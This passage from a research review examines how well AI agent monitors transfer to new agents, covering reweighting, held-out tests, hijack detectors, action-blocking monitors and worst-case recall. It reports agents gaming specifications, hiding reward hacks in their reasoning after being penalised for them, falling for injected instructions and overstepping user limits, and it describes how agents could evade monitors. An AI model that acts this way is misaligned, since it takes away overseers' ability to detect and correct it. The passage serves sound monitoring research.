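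Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences of actions and found it more accurate than weighting alone in most of their tests. One test was a standard exercise in which a car has to climb a hill. The car has three possible actions, and two numbers describe its situation. The gain may disappear with text. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the best doubly robust method ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than judging new responses without weights did. Most of its accuracy came from the new responses it also used, and the weighted correction added mainly noise.

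Liu and colleagues avoid reweighting by training a simulator of the environment on old logs and letting the new agent act inside it. They report accurate rankings of agents on several kinds of task. The method depends on the simulator staying accurate when the new agent does things the old one didn't, and errors can build up from step to step. The simulator sends the agent numerical vectors, which would have to be converted to text before an ordinary monitor could read them.

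### Estimated weights and thresholds

When action probabilities are unavailable, a classifier can estimate the weights from unlabelled runs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, the case's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p).

Full trajectories are hard to reweight because agents are so recognisable. A classifier that identifies the old agent with near certainty gives every old recording a weight close to zero. Restricting the classifier to a few features, such as run length and the tools used, avoids this, but those features must then capture every difference between the agents that affects the monitor. Misbehaviour is also rare, so the classifier mostly learns how the two agents' harmless runs differ. The weights are therefore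 more useful for estimating the monitor's false positive rate than its recall.

Tibshirani and colleagues use the weights for conformal prediction, a way of setting limits with a guaranteed error rate. It could set a monitor's threshold at, for example, the tenth-lowest score among 99 recorded positives. If the next positive comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the monitor has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. A new agent breaks this guarantee, but weighting the recorded scores restores it if the weights are right and there is overlap.

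Their test used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables. After an artificial covariate shift, limits meant to cover 90% of cases covered only 82.2%. Coverage returned to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. Five numbers are much simpler than a transcript of thousands of tokens, but the method does fail safely, because if a new positive would carry more than a tenth of the total weight, the threshold drops so low that the monitor flags everything.

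*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a guarantee that holds across a chosen family of shifts instead of a single known one. A developer could use the same idea to set a threshold that catches 90% of each known type of cheat. The guarantee would hold for any mix of those types, so the developer wouldn't need to measure the new agent's mix. Hard-to-spot types would require a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms, and the guarantee wouldn't cover types missing from the list.

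### Premise 4

Read strictly, premise 4 is correct. Every method here that estimates the monitor's recall on the new agent needs that agent's action probabilities, a set of its runs, or the proportion of its failures that belong to each type. Old recordings contain none of these. Without them, developers can still set a threshold that catches 90% of every known type of cheat, but this gives only a minimum recall, and only for types already in the recordings.

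If researchers can easily get some information about the new agent, whether reweighting works depends on how much the agent has changed. Reweighting could work for a minor update with short runs and known probabilities, though a new system prompt was already too large a change in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment. For a new model on long tasks, weighting whole trajectories won't work in practice. The most promising alternative is weighting by failure type, because its precision doesn't collapse as trajectories get longer. It can turn an old score into a reasonable estimate for the new agent if the list of failure types is complete and the monitor's recall on each type is the same for both agents. No formula can establish either condition, but researchers can test the second by checking whether a monitor's recall on one agent predicts its recall on another.

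## Tests on agents, failures and periods left out of the data

The most direct way to test whether a monitor will work on a new agent is to treat an old agent as new. Researchers set aside all of that agent's trajectories, develop the monitor on the other agents' trajectories, and then score it on the ones they set aside.

A simpler approach is to divide the trajectories at random. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 runs from each of six agents, and a researcher keeps back a random tenth for testing. The test set then contains about 100 runs from each agent. But the monitor has already seen about 900 other runs by the same agent, often with the same cheats, so its score says little about an unfamiliar agent. What the score does show depends on what the researcher leaves out:

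| Left out of development | Example | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | A tenth of each agent's runs | Performance on more runs like the old ones |
| One agent | Every run by the sixth agent | Performance on another agent doing similar work |
| One kind of failure | Every run in which an agent special-cases the tests | Performance on misbehaviour that nobody prepared for |
| A later period | Every run after a certain date | Performance on whatever comes next |

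A new agent may come with new tools, longer tasks and new ways of cheating. Leaving out a later period comes closest to that situation, but if the monitor's score drops, the test can't show which change caused it. Leaving out one agent isolates the effect of the agent, provided all the agents did the same tasks with the same tools.

These tests also apply to a monitor that was not trained for the job, such as a prompted language model. Its developers still chose the prompt and threshold by looking at particular runs, so a fair test needs different runs.

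### Leaving out one agent

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, left out one agent in this way. Their dataset has 31,264 trajectories from six models, all running in the same agent software, OpenClaw, on the same collection of tool-use tasks. They looked for "process anomalies", such as writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity in the request, or ignoring an error. These are mostly careless rather than deceptive. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, supplied the labels.

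Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to detect these anomalies. They then repeated the training without any runs by gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, and scored the new detector on 455 of that model's runs. It reached an F1 of 0.767, compared with 0.793 for the detector that had trained on all six agents. F1 is calculated from precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

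The published rates imply that 73 of the 455 runs were anomalous, and that the detector flagged 73 runs, 56 of them correctly. Replacing two of the wrong flags with correct ones would have closed the gap. The change of agent therefore reduced the detector's measured performance very little, although 73 anomalous runs are too few to rule out a somewhat larger loss. From sampling error alone, the 77% recall could be anywhere from about 66% to 85%.

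The detector's scores varied much more between agents, even when it had trained on all of them. The table compares the detector with GPT-5.4, which Liu and colleagues prompted to do the same job without training.

| Agent | Released | Anomalous runs in the test set | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | GPT-5.4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 86 of 423 (20%) | 0.633 | 0.552 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 37 of 460 (8%) | 0.689 | 0.220 |
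| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 73 of 455 (16%) | 0.793 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 78 of 440 (18%) | 0.753 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 58 of 430 (13%) | 0.702 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 59 of 438 (13%) | 0.810 | 0.432 |

Part of this spread comes from differences in how common anomalous runs are for each agent, because F1 includes precision, which falls when anomalous runs are rarer. Over the whole test set, GPT-5.4 caught 81% of the anomalous runs and flagged about 35% of the normal ones. If it had those rates on every agent, its F1 would be 0.28 on GLM-4.5-Air and 0.51 on DeepSeek-R1, not far from the actual 0.22 and 0.55. GPT-5.4 may therefore be about as good at detecting anomalies in one agent's runs as in another's.

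The fine-tuned detector also caught 81% of the anomalous runs but flagged only 7% of the normal ones. At those rates, it should have scored about 0.78 on DeepSeek-R1, where anomalies were most common, but it scored 0.633, its worst result. If a detector can do this badly on an agent whose runs it was trained on, a good result on one held-out agent is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

The held-out agent, gpt-oss-20B, is also older than all three Qwen models, as the table shows, so the detector had trained on both older and newer agents. A company's monitor doesn't have this advantage, because it must check agents newer than all of its recordings. A stricter test would train the detector on the three agents from 2025 and score it on the three from 2026. The released data include runs from all six, so other researchers could try this.

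The shared tasks and labeller also made the test easier. The detector had probably seen other agents attempt many of the tasks in its test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled both the training and test runs, so the detector could also score well by learning patterns in that model's labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's labels matched those of human reviewers on 280 of 300 runs, but only 25 of the 300 were anomalous, so labelling every run normal would have matched the reviewers on 275.

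### Leaving out a kind of failure

A new agent may also misbehave in ways that no old agent did. Some misbehaviour, such as insecure code, is easy to collect in bulk, and developers might hope that a monitor trained on it would recognise other kinds. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning small language models on such data and scoring how well they recognised "specification gaming", in which a model exploits a loophole in how a task is set or graded. They elicited the gaming with planted hints, such as a note that the system accepts the model's own report of whether the tests passed without checking it.

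Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on safety violations in code. Its miss rate on those violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. When they trained it on all their data, which still included no specification gaming, it missed 70% of specification gaming in code. They conclude that training helps mainly with misbehaviour similar to that in the training data.

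They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and this time also published full false positive rates. Each cell below gives the share of misbehaviour missed, then the share of harmless cases flagged.

| Training data | Safety violations in code | Specification gaming in code | Specification gaming in answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% / 39.5% | 43.3% / 46.6% | 37.2% / 12.8% |
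| Safety violations in code | 0.3% / 2.9% | 89.9% / 1.0% | 55.7% / 0.2% |
| All training data | 0.4% / 0.8% | 77.9% / 0.7% | 42.0% / 0.9% |

The miss rates follow the same pattern as before, but the false positive rates complicate the conclusion. Without training, the model caught 57% of the gaming in code but also flagged 47% of the harmless code, so its flags were little better than guesses. After training on all the data, it caught only 22% of the gaming but flagged less than 1% of the harmless code. In 1,000 cases, 100 of which involve gaming, the untrained model would flag 57 cases of gaming and about 419 harmless cases, while the trained one would flag 22 and about 6.

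Training therefore made the monitor much less likely to flag anything unfamiliar, which is partly a problem with its threshold. It may still have distinguished gaming from honest work, since its few flags were mostly correct. The published results include only yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't show how much more gaming the trained monitor would catch at a lower threshold. On answers to questions, training on all the data arguably helped, because false alarms fell from 12.8% to 0.9% while the miss rate rose by only five percentage points.

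A company that used the trained monitor would see excellent results on the misbehaviour it knew about and few false alarms, but the monitor would still miss more than three-quarters of the gaming in code.

### Leaving out later periods

Security researchers had the same problem earlier with malware, which keeps changing after a classifier is trained. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. With the usual random splits, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

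Random splits inflate the scores because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set, so the classifier has been trained on close relatives of most of the malware in the test set. In real use, new families appear that were not in the training data. Recordings of agents have a similar structure, since one agent may use the same cheat on hundreds of tasks.

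Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The harmful and harmless examples in each test period must come from the same period.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of harmful examples.

Without the second rule, a classifier can succeed by recognising the date. For instance, if all the malware in the dataset is older than a certain Android feature, the classifier can label any app that uses the feature as harmless. MALT's sandbagging data have an equivalent flaw, because a classifier can succeed by recognising the source model.

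They also proposed a score that averages a classifier's monthly results, so that one that starts well but decays quickly isn't overrated. This changed the ranking. MaMaDroid had the best published result, an F1 of up to 0.99, but on data in which 86% of the apps were malicious. In random tests with a realistic share of malware, DREBIN and a third classifier, based on deep learning, did about equally well. In the time-ordered test, the deep-learning classifier came first with an average of 0.64 and MaMaDroid came last, although DREBIN beat the deep-learning classifier for the first few months.

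Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, ran a time-ordered test of detectors for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, adding its own labels for the new prompts to the training data as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the fixed one missed 4.2%. Retraining on human labels did no better, so in this case the detector could be kept up to date without new human labels after the first month.

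This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data, the updated detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other. A detector that labels its own training data can't learn from an attack it labels harmless. The extended edition of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that malware classifiers, too, may not perform consistently over time even when retrained.

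The numbers don't transfer to agent monitors, because these detectors read users' prompts and the changes came from people inventing new attacks. Piet and colleagues also drew most of the jailbreaks by repeatedly sampling 76 prompts from one website, weighted by each prompt's popularity at the time. The result about slow and sudden change is more relevant, because a company replaces one agent with another on a single day. That is more like a new kind of attack appearing than like gradual drift. If the new agent cheats in a way that the monitor always misses, retraining the monitor on its own verdicts will make it classify that cheating as harmless.

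### Models that judge their own work

Recordings can also mislead when the monitor and the agent are the same model. A coding agent may write a patch (a set of changes to a program) and then judge, in the same conversation, whether it is good enough to use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are more lenient in that conversation than when they judge the same work in a new one.

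In the main experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software projects, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when it rated a patch in a later turn of the conversation in which it had written the patch, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose the most for failing patches, so the bias was greatest on the patches a monitor most needs to catch.

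Khullar and colleagues also had a model judge patches it had not written. In this off-policy test, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation's layout made the patch look like the judge's own work. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on another model's recorded patches would therefore see no problem, and might choose a threshold that missed its target once the agent reviewed its own patches.

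The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the off-policy test. In the chart's caption, Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches off-policy and GPT-5 rates its own, but the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor for both sets of scores. If the caption is right, the two results come from different judges, and some of the gap could reflect the judges' abilities. GPT-5's own drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is better evidence, because only the layout of the conversation changed.

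The result is about self-monitoring and does not show that a separate monitor will fail on a new agent. A separate monitor reads the trajectory in a new conversation, and in that setting GPT-5 judged even its own patches almost perfectly. Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the work into a new conversation before judging it.

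### Levels, rankings and thresholds

In Liu and colleagues' test, changing the agent had little effect on the detector's score, the ranking of monitors or the suitability of the threshold. The held-out detector's F1 barely fell and, at 0.767, remained well above GPT-5.4's 0.483. The detector also flagged 16% of the runs, which matched the true share of anomalous runs, so its threshold still suited the new agent. However, the new agent used the same software on the same tasks.

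In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined what happens when other things change along with the agent. They reviewed eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal agents. Eight tested some kind of change, such as new tasks, tools or types of anomaly, but none of the changes the paper lists was a new agent.

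In one study, researchers trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic trajectories in which many of the agents fall for hidden instructions. Leaving tasks out of the training data hardly affected the detectors' performance, but leaving out tools made it worse. The gaps between detectors narrowed as "tool coverage" fell, meaning the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool from the training data. Below about 50% coverage, the detectors' ranking reversed. The best detector on familiar tools could therefore be the worst one for an agent that uses mostly new tools.

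Part of the cause was technical. One detector replaced the name of every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the detector never learned how to treat it and responded to it arbitrarily. Randomly replacing some tool names with the placeholder during training removed this detector's reversal, and a similar change reduced another detector's reversal to a near tie. Developers can make this change without knowing what tools the next agent will have.

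Thresholds were harder to keep reliable. Abbasi and colleagues set each one to catch 80% of the hijacked runs in the detector's training data, and these thresholds failed when the tools changed. One detector describes each step in a way that also covers unfamiliar tools, so it had no untrained placeholder for them. Its threshold still shifted when the agent's work moved to a new area, such as from email to banking.

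Abbasi and colleagues' hardest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of real models under similar attacks. No detector trained on AgentDrift could distinguish hijacked from normal runs there, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the same detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. Each benchmark contained superficial clues, such as fixed attack phrases, that predicted its own labels but not the other's. The test changed the agents, tools, attacks and meaning of the labels together, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to the agents. It does show that a detector can score almost perfectly on one benchmark and no better than chance on another.

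### Trained and general-purpose monitors

A general-purpose language model prompted to detect misbehaviour may work better on a new agent than a monitor trained on old recordings. A trained monitor can pick up shortcuts, such as one agent's writing style. A prompted model hasn't been trained on a particular benchmark, so it hasn't learned that benchmark's quirks. It relies on a description of the misbehaviour, which can stay the same when the agent changes.

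Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the AgentDojo runs where the trained detectors did no better than chance. GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked runs, so the figure mostly reflects performance on one agent.

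The prompt's threshold performed much worse. AlignmentCheck flags a run if it flags any single action, and if 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than 10% of the runs it flagged would be hijacked ones. Its users therefore still needed to set a new threshold, despite its high AUROC on an unfamiliar benchmark.

In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, by contrast, their trained detector beat GPT-5.4 on all six agents. But GPT-5.4 had received only a brief instruction, while the detector had learned from thousands of examples what counted as an anomaly. Liu and colleagues later gave several general-purpose models the full labelling guide and scored them on the 300 human-labelled runs. GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 0.286 to 0.557, close to the trained detector's 0.583. MiniMax-M3 reached 0.704 and Gemma 4 31B 0.750. The trained detector no longer had a large lead, but the order of the scores is uncertain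 because, with only 25 anomalous runs, their uncertainty ranges overlap.

*BraveGuard* (2026) reports results more favourable to training. Monitors trained on runs of the OpenClaw software consistently outperformed general-purpose models, whichever agent produced the test runs. On runs by GPT-5.5, the OpenClaw-trained monitors averaged 82% accuracy, while existing safety classifiers averaged 39%. Those classifiers were also trained, but mainly for prompts and conversations, so their poor results are further evidence that training transfers badly to a different kind of material. The successful monitors were tested on runs of the same agent software they had trained on.

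Training a monitor seems worthwhile when the new agent will use software and do tasks similar to those in the training data. When the tools or tasks will also change, a general-purpose model given a detailed definition of the misbehaviour is probably the safer choice. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compares a trained monitor with a well-instructed general-purpose model on an agent newer than all the training data.

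## Agents that respond to the monitor

The tests in the previous section all used trajectories produced without the monitor. A deployed monitor can change what the agent does. Suppose a coding agent tries to edit a failing test and the monitor blocks the edit. The agent might then fix the bug, report that it is stuck, or special-case the test inputs. Trajectories recorded without the monitor don't show which it would do.

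A monitor can affect an agent's behaviour by intervening during a run, as in that example. It can also affect training if a developer penalises whatever the monitor flags and the next version of the agent learns from the penalties. An agent that knows or guesses it is being monitored may also deliberately avoid anything the monitor would flag, even if nobody has ever blocked or penalised the agent.

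In the recall formula from the opening section, swapping the agent changed how likely each trajectory was and left the monitor's verdicts alone. If the agent responds to the monitor, swapping the monitor changes both:

recall(m, π) = sum over positive trajectories of P(trajectory | π, m, positive) × flag_m(trajectory)

Here m is the monitor and π is the agent's policy. Each monitor now has its own distribution of trajectories, so no single set of recordings can give a fair comparison of two monitors.

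### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with settings θ, and ℓ for a measure of the model's error on one case. The model's "performative risk" is its average error on the cases that its own use produces:

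PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A benchmark measures a new monitor's average error on cases that arose under an old monitor, or under none. Its error on the cases that arise once it is in use can be very different. For example, suppose an agent cheats either by editing the tests or by special-casing them, and shifts towards whichever cheat the current monitor tends to miss. The "edit monitor" catches 95% of test edits and 20% of special-casing, the "special-casing monitor" catches 20% of test edits and 95% of special-casing, and the "even monitor" catches 70% of both. The table shows each monitor's recall on recordings made under different conditions, using invented shares for the two cheats.

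| Monitor in use during recording | Test edits / special-casing | Edit monitor | Special-casing monitor | Even monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80/20 | 80% | 35% | 70% |
| Edit monitor | 30/70 | 42.5% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Special-casing monitor | 90/10 | 87.5% | 27.5% | 70% |
| Even monitor | 80/20 | 80% | 35% | 70% |

A developer with recordings made without a monitor would choose the edit monitor, expecting a recall of 80%, but would get 42.5%. On new recordings, the special-casing monitor would score best, at 72.5%, but its recall in use would be only 27.5%, and the edit monitor would score best on the next recordings. The developer could keep switching between the two forever, even with fresh recordings of the right agent at every step. The even monitor would catch 70% throughout, but it would never have the best score on the latest recordings.

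Perdomo and colleagues would call the even monitor "performatively optimal" among the three, because it does best on the trajectories that its own use produces. None of the three is "performatively stable", because none is still the best choice on the trajectories recorded while it was in use. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the cases. The agent in the example reacts too sharply to meet the second condition. A stable model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable models settle on the one with the highest performative risk, which is a model's error on the cases that its own use produces.

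The theory assumes that using the same model (here, the monitor) twice produces the same distribution of cases. A new agent breaks this assumption because it may respond differently to the same monitor. A developer who had measured how the old agent reacts to being blocked would have to repeat the measurement on the new one.

### When the monitor blocks actions

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that approve or refuse each action before it runs. The agents were doing security testing, where the same scan can be permitted on one machine and forbidden on another. In each of the 30 tasks, the most direct route to the goal breaks a limit in the user's instructions. In one task, the agent may read the support tickets visible to its account but must not change who owns a ticket. It then finds an internal address that reassigns tickets on request.

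The benchmark has 100 trajectories, containing 4,897 actions, from agents built on five models, one each from Anthropic, Alibaba, Moonshot, Google and OpenAI. Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, labelled every action after seeing everything that led up to it. They judged about 377 of the actions (7.7%) to be violations. Caldwell and colleagues did not add extra violations, so precision on the benchmark at least reflects how often these agents commit violations on these tasks.

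The testers, who were among the paper's own authors, all agreed on 88.1% of actions. Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the others, which gave an average F1 of 0.78 and a range from 0.63 to 0.89. They then tested eight language models as monitors, each with five different amounts of context. Every monitor saw the proposed action and a set of general rules. Some of the results were:

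| Monitor | What else it read | Recall | Precision | F1 | Actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | User's instructions | 79% | 40% | 0.53 | 15.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Whole transcript | 86% | 53% | 0.66 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | User's instructions | 94% | 39% | 0.55 | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User's instructions | 81% | 42% | 0.55 | 14.7% |
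| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instructions and earlier actions | 43% | 58% | 0.49 | 5.6% |

GLM-5.2, an open model, had the best F1, at 0.66. Caldwell and colleagues ran each of the 40 combinations once on the same data, so the top score probably slightly overstates the model's performance. With one partial exception, monitors that saw only the general rules caught almost no violations, because the limits were in the user's instructions. More context did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about half as many violations when it could see the agent's earlier actions.

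All these scores come from replays of recorded trajectories, in which the test software ran the monitor on every action. If the monitor refused an action, the replay continued with the next recorded action as if the refused one had run. In real use, the refused action would not run, and the agent would receive a notice of the refusal, which could affect its next action.

With the best combination, the monitor refused about six actions in an average run of 49. If the refusals were spread evenly, the first would come around the eighth action, and the remaining five-sixths of the run could not have happened as recorded with that monitor in place. Refusals probably cluster in the runs where the agent oversteps, so many recordings would stay valid for longer. But nearly half of the refusals were mistakes, so honest runs would change too.

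Replay tests whether a monitor judges an action correctly given a particular history. It can't measure how much harm gets through, because that depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a monitor refuses 86% of violations. If the agent gives up after one refusal, 14% of violations go ahead. If the agent tries up to five times and the verdicts are independent, 53% go ahead (1 − 0.86⁵). A monitor that remembers its earlier refusals might instead become stricter with each attempt. A recall of 86% on replay is consistent with all of these outcomes. Agents do differ in how they respond to refusals, as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did when Anthropic continued its incident runs.

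A live test would compare runs in which the monitor can refuse the target agent's actions with runs on the same tasks in which it only records its verdicts. It would show how often at least one violation goes ahead in a run and how often the agent still finishes its task within the limits. It would also show how the agent responds to a mistaken refusal, perhaps by abandoning legitimate work or looking for a riskier route.

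Such a test takes much more work than a replay. Reliably distinguishing a 10% rate of runs with a violation from a 5% rate takes about 430 runs in each group. At 49 actions per run, that is more than 40,000 new actions to label. Restarting old runs at the point of refusal and letting the target agent continue would take less work. However, the developer would have to restore the environment to its state at that moment, and the runs would still begin with the old agent's choices.

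Caldwell and colleagues also did not test whether a misaligned agent or a hostile website could manipulate the monitor through the text it reads, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what a monitor safely gains from reading more of the transcript.

### When the monitor shapes training

A monitor that reads only finished runs can still change later ones if developers train agents on its verdicts. If training penalizes visible cheating, an agent can reduce the penalty by cheating less or by making its cheating less visible.

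Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that the 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that hacking had more than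 halved.

A monitor that caught every openly discussed hack and no silent ones would have caught 89% of all hacks in recordings from the start of this run and 64% in recordings from the end. The penalty probably caused this drop, since open mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where whatever assigned the penalty could not see the reasoning. But Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

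Other companies have made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. At OpenAI, some of the models that graded training runs could see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. Such exposure therefore does not always do measurable harm, but a developer choosing a monitor still needs to know whether it happened to the target agent, and recordings of older agents can't show this.

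The damage may also be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) trained models further, rewarding reasoning that was informative about the model's output, without using a monitor or any labels. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had been trained against a monitor. The extra training also changes an agent's policy, though, so scores from before it may no longer apply.

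### Monitors kept out of training

An informal study posted on a web forum suggests that training an agent against one monitor can weaken another, even when the second is kept out of training so that the agent never learns from its verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on short programming exercises that it could pass by hardcoding the expected answer. In each run, they penalised whatever one monitor flagged as suspicious, then tested how well the others worked. The six monitors were two language models, each used with and without access to the reasoning, and two probes. The probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so any decline in their performance came from changes in what the trained model wrote.

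The study separates two kinds of failure. In one, cheating gets lower suspicion scores than before, so an old threshold misses more of it, though the monitor may still score cheats above honest answers. In the other, the scores for cheats and honest answers move closer together, so no threshold works as well as before. The researchers measure the gap by d′, the number of standard deviations between the two average scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, it converts directly to AUROC:

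AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one run, training against the weaker language model reduced d′ from 3.75 to 1.25 for the stronger one, which was not involved in training. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to about 0.81. The stronger monitor still found the cheats suspicious. It got worse because the model's honest answers had begun to look suspicious as well.

On average, training an agent against a probe worsened all the language-model monitors, and training it against the weaker language model worsened the probes. Training against the stronger language model improved most of the other monitors. Training against one monitor seemed to lower the other monitors' suspicion scores more readily than it reduced their ability to tell bad runs from good ones. If that pattern holds, using the new agent's runs to reset the threshold would recover much of the lost performance.

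These results are tentative. They come from a few dozen runs of one small model on one simple kind of exercise, and many of the error ranges are wide. The researchers advise against putting much confidence in any single correlation. Most of the monitors also got slightly worse when no monitor was used in training, so part of the decline comes from ordinary changes in the agent. Still, the study shows that a monitor's old score may not hold even if that monitor was not used in training.

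### Average and worst-case recall

An agent that deliberately avoids a monitor can choose whatever the monitor is worst at detecting. An average over old recordings says little about such an agent, because its choices depend on the monitor's weaknesses. One alternative is to test the monitor on a set of different policies and report the lowest result:

average recall = sum over policies of (weight of the policy × recall on it)

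worst-case recall = lowest recall on any policy in the set

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour under each of nine policies and 40% under a tenth. If the policies are weighted equally, its average recall is 85%, but its worst-case recall is 40%.

A monitor's average recall correctly estimates how much misbehaviour it will miss if each policy is weighted by how likely the target agent is to follow it. An agent that responds to the monitor is more likely to follow policies on which recall is low, but nobody knows how much more likely.

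A developer can calculate worst-case recall without weighting the ten policies. As with an unknown failure mix, recall can't fall below the lowest figure for any one policy, here 40%, even if the agent chooses its mixture of policies after studying the monitor. Choosing a monitor by its worst-case recall also avoids the loop in the earlier example. Across agents that only edit tests and agents that only special-case them, worst-case recall is 20% for the edit monitor and 70% for the even monitor, so the developer would choose the even monitor at the start.

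The guarantee covers only the policies in the set, so adding an eleventh policy could lower the worst-case result but never raise it. A low result is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, while a high result may only mean that the researchers did not look hard enough for one. In a case study in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how the researchers produced the test transcripts.

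Chance also pulls the lowest result down. If a monitor's true recall is 90% under each of 20 policies, and researchers test it on 50 positives from each, the lowest of the 20 measured recalls will typically be a little over 80%. Retesting the monitor on fresh trajectories from the policy with the lowest result removes this bias.

Critics can object that worst-case tests are unrealistic. Almost any monitor will miss some conceivable trajectory, so its worst-case performance over all possible policies is close to zero, which is no use to a developer. A determined search may also find trajectories that no real agent would produce. A company that chose its monitor on that basis could end up with more false alarms and worse detection of ordinary cheating. Some evidence suggests that deliberate avoidance is uncommon today. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring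 in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Defenders of worst-case tests usually reply that these tests measure what an agent could do undetected if it tried to evade the monitor, which matters even if no current agent is trying. Developers can also make the tests more realistic by including only policies that the target agent could follow with its own tools and abilities. This excludes impossible trajectories, but it doesn't show how likely the remaining ones are.

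Much of the disagreement is about that likelihood. If p is the share of misbehaviour that comes from an agent deliberately exploiting the monitor's weakest point, then

expected recall = (1 − p) × average recall + p × worst-case recall

If recall is 90% on average and 40% in the worst case, expected recall is 89.5% when p is 1% and 65% when p is 50%. A company that mainly wants to count everyday cheating can reasonably assume a small p and rely on the average. Most cases of rare and serious harm, such as an agent secretly disabling its own oversight, would probably be deliberate. For these cases, p could be close to 1 even if it is tiny across all misbehaviour, and the worst case would then be the better guide.

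## Measuring a monitor on a new agent's real activity

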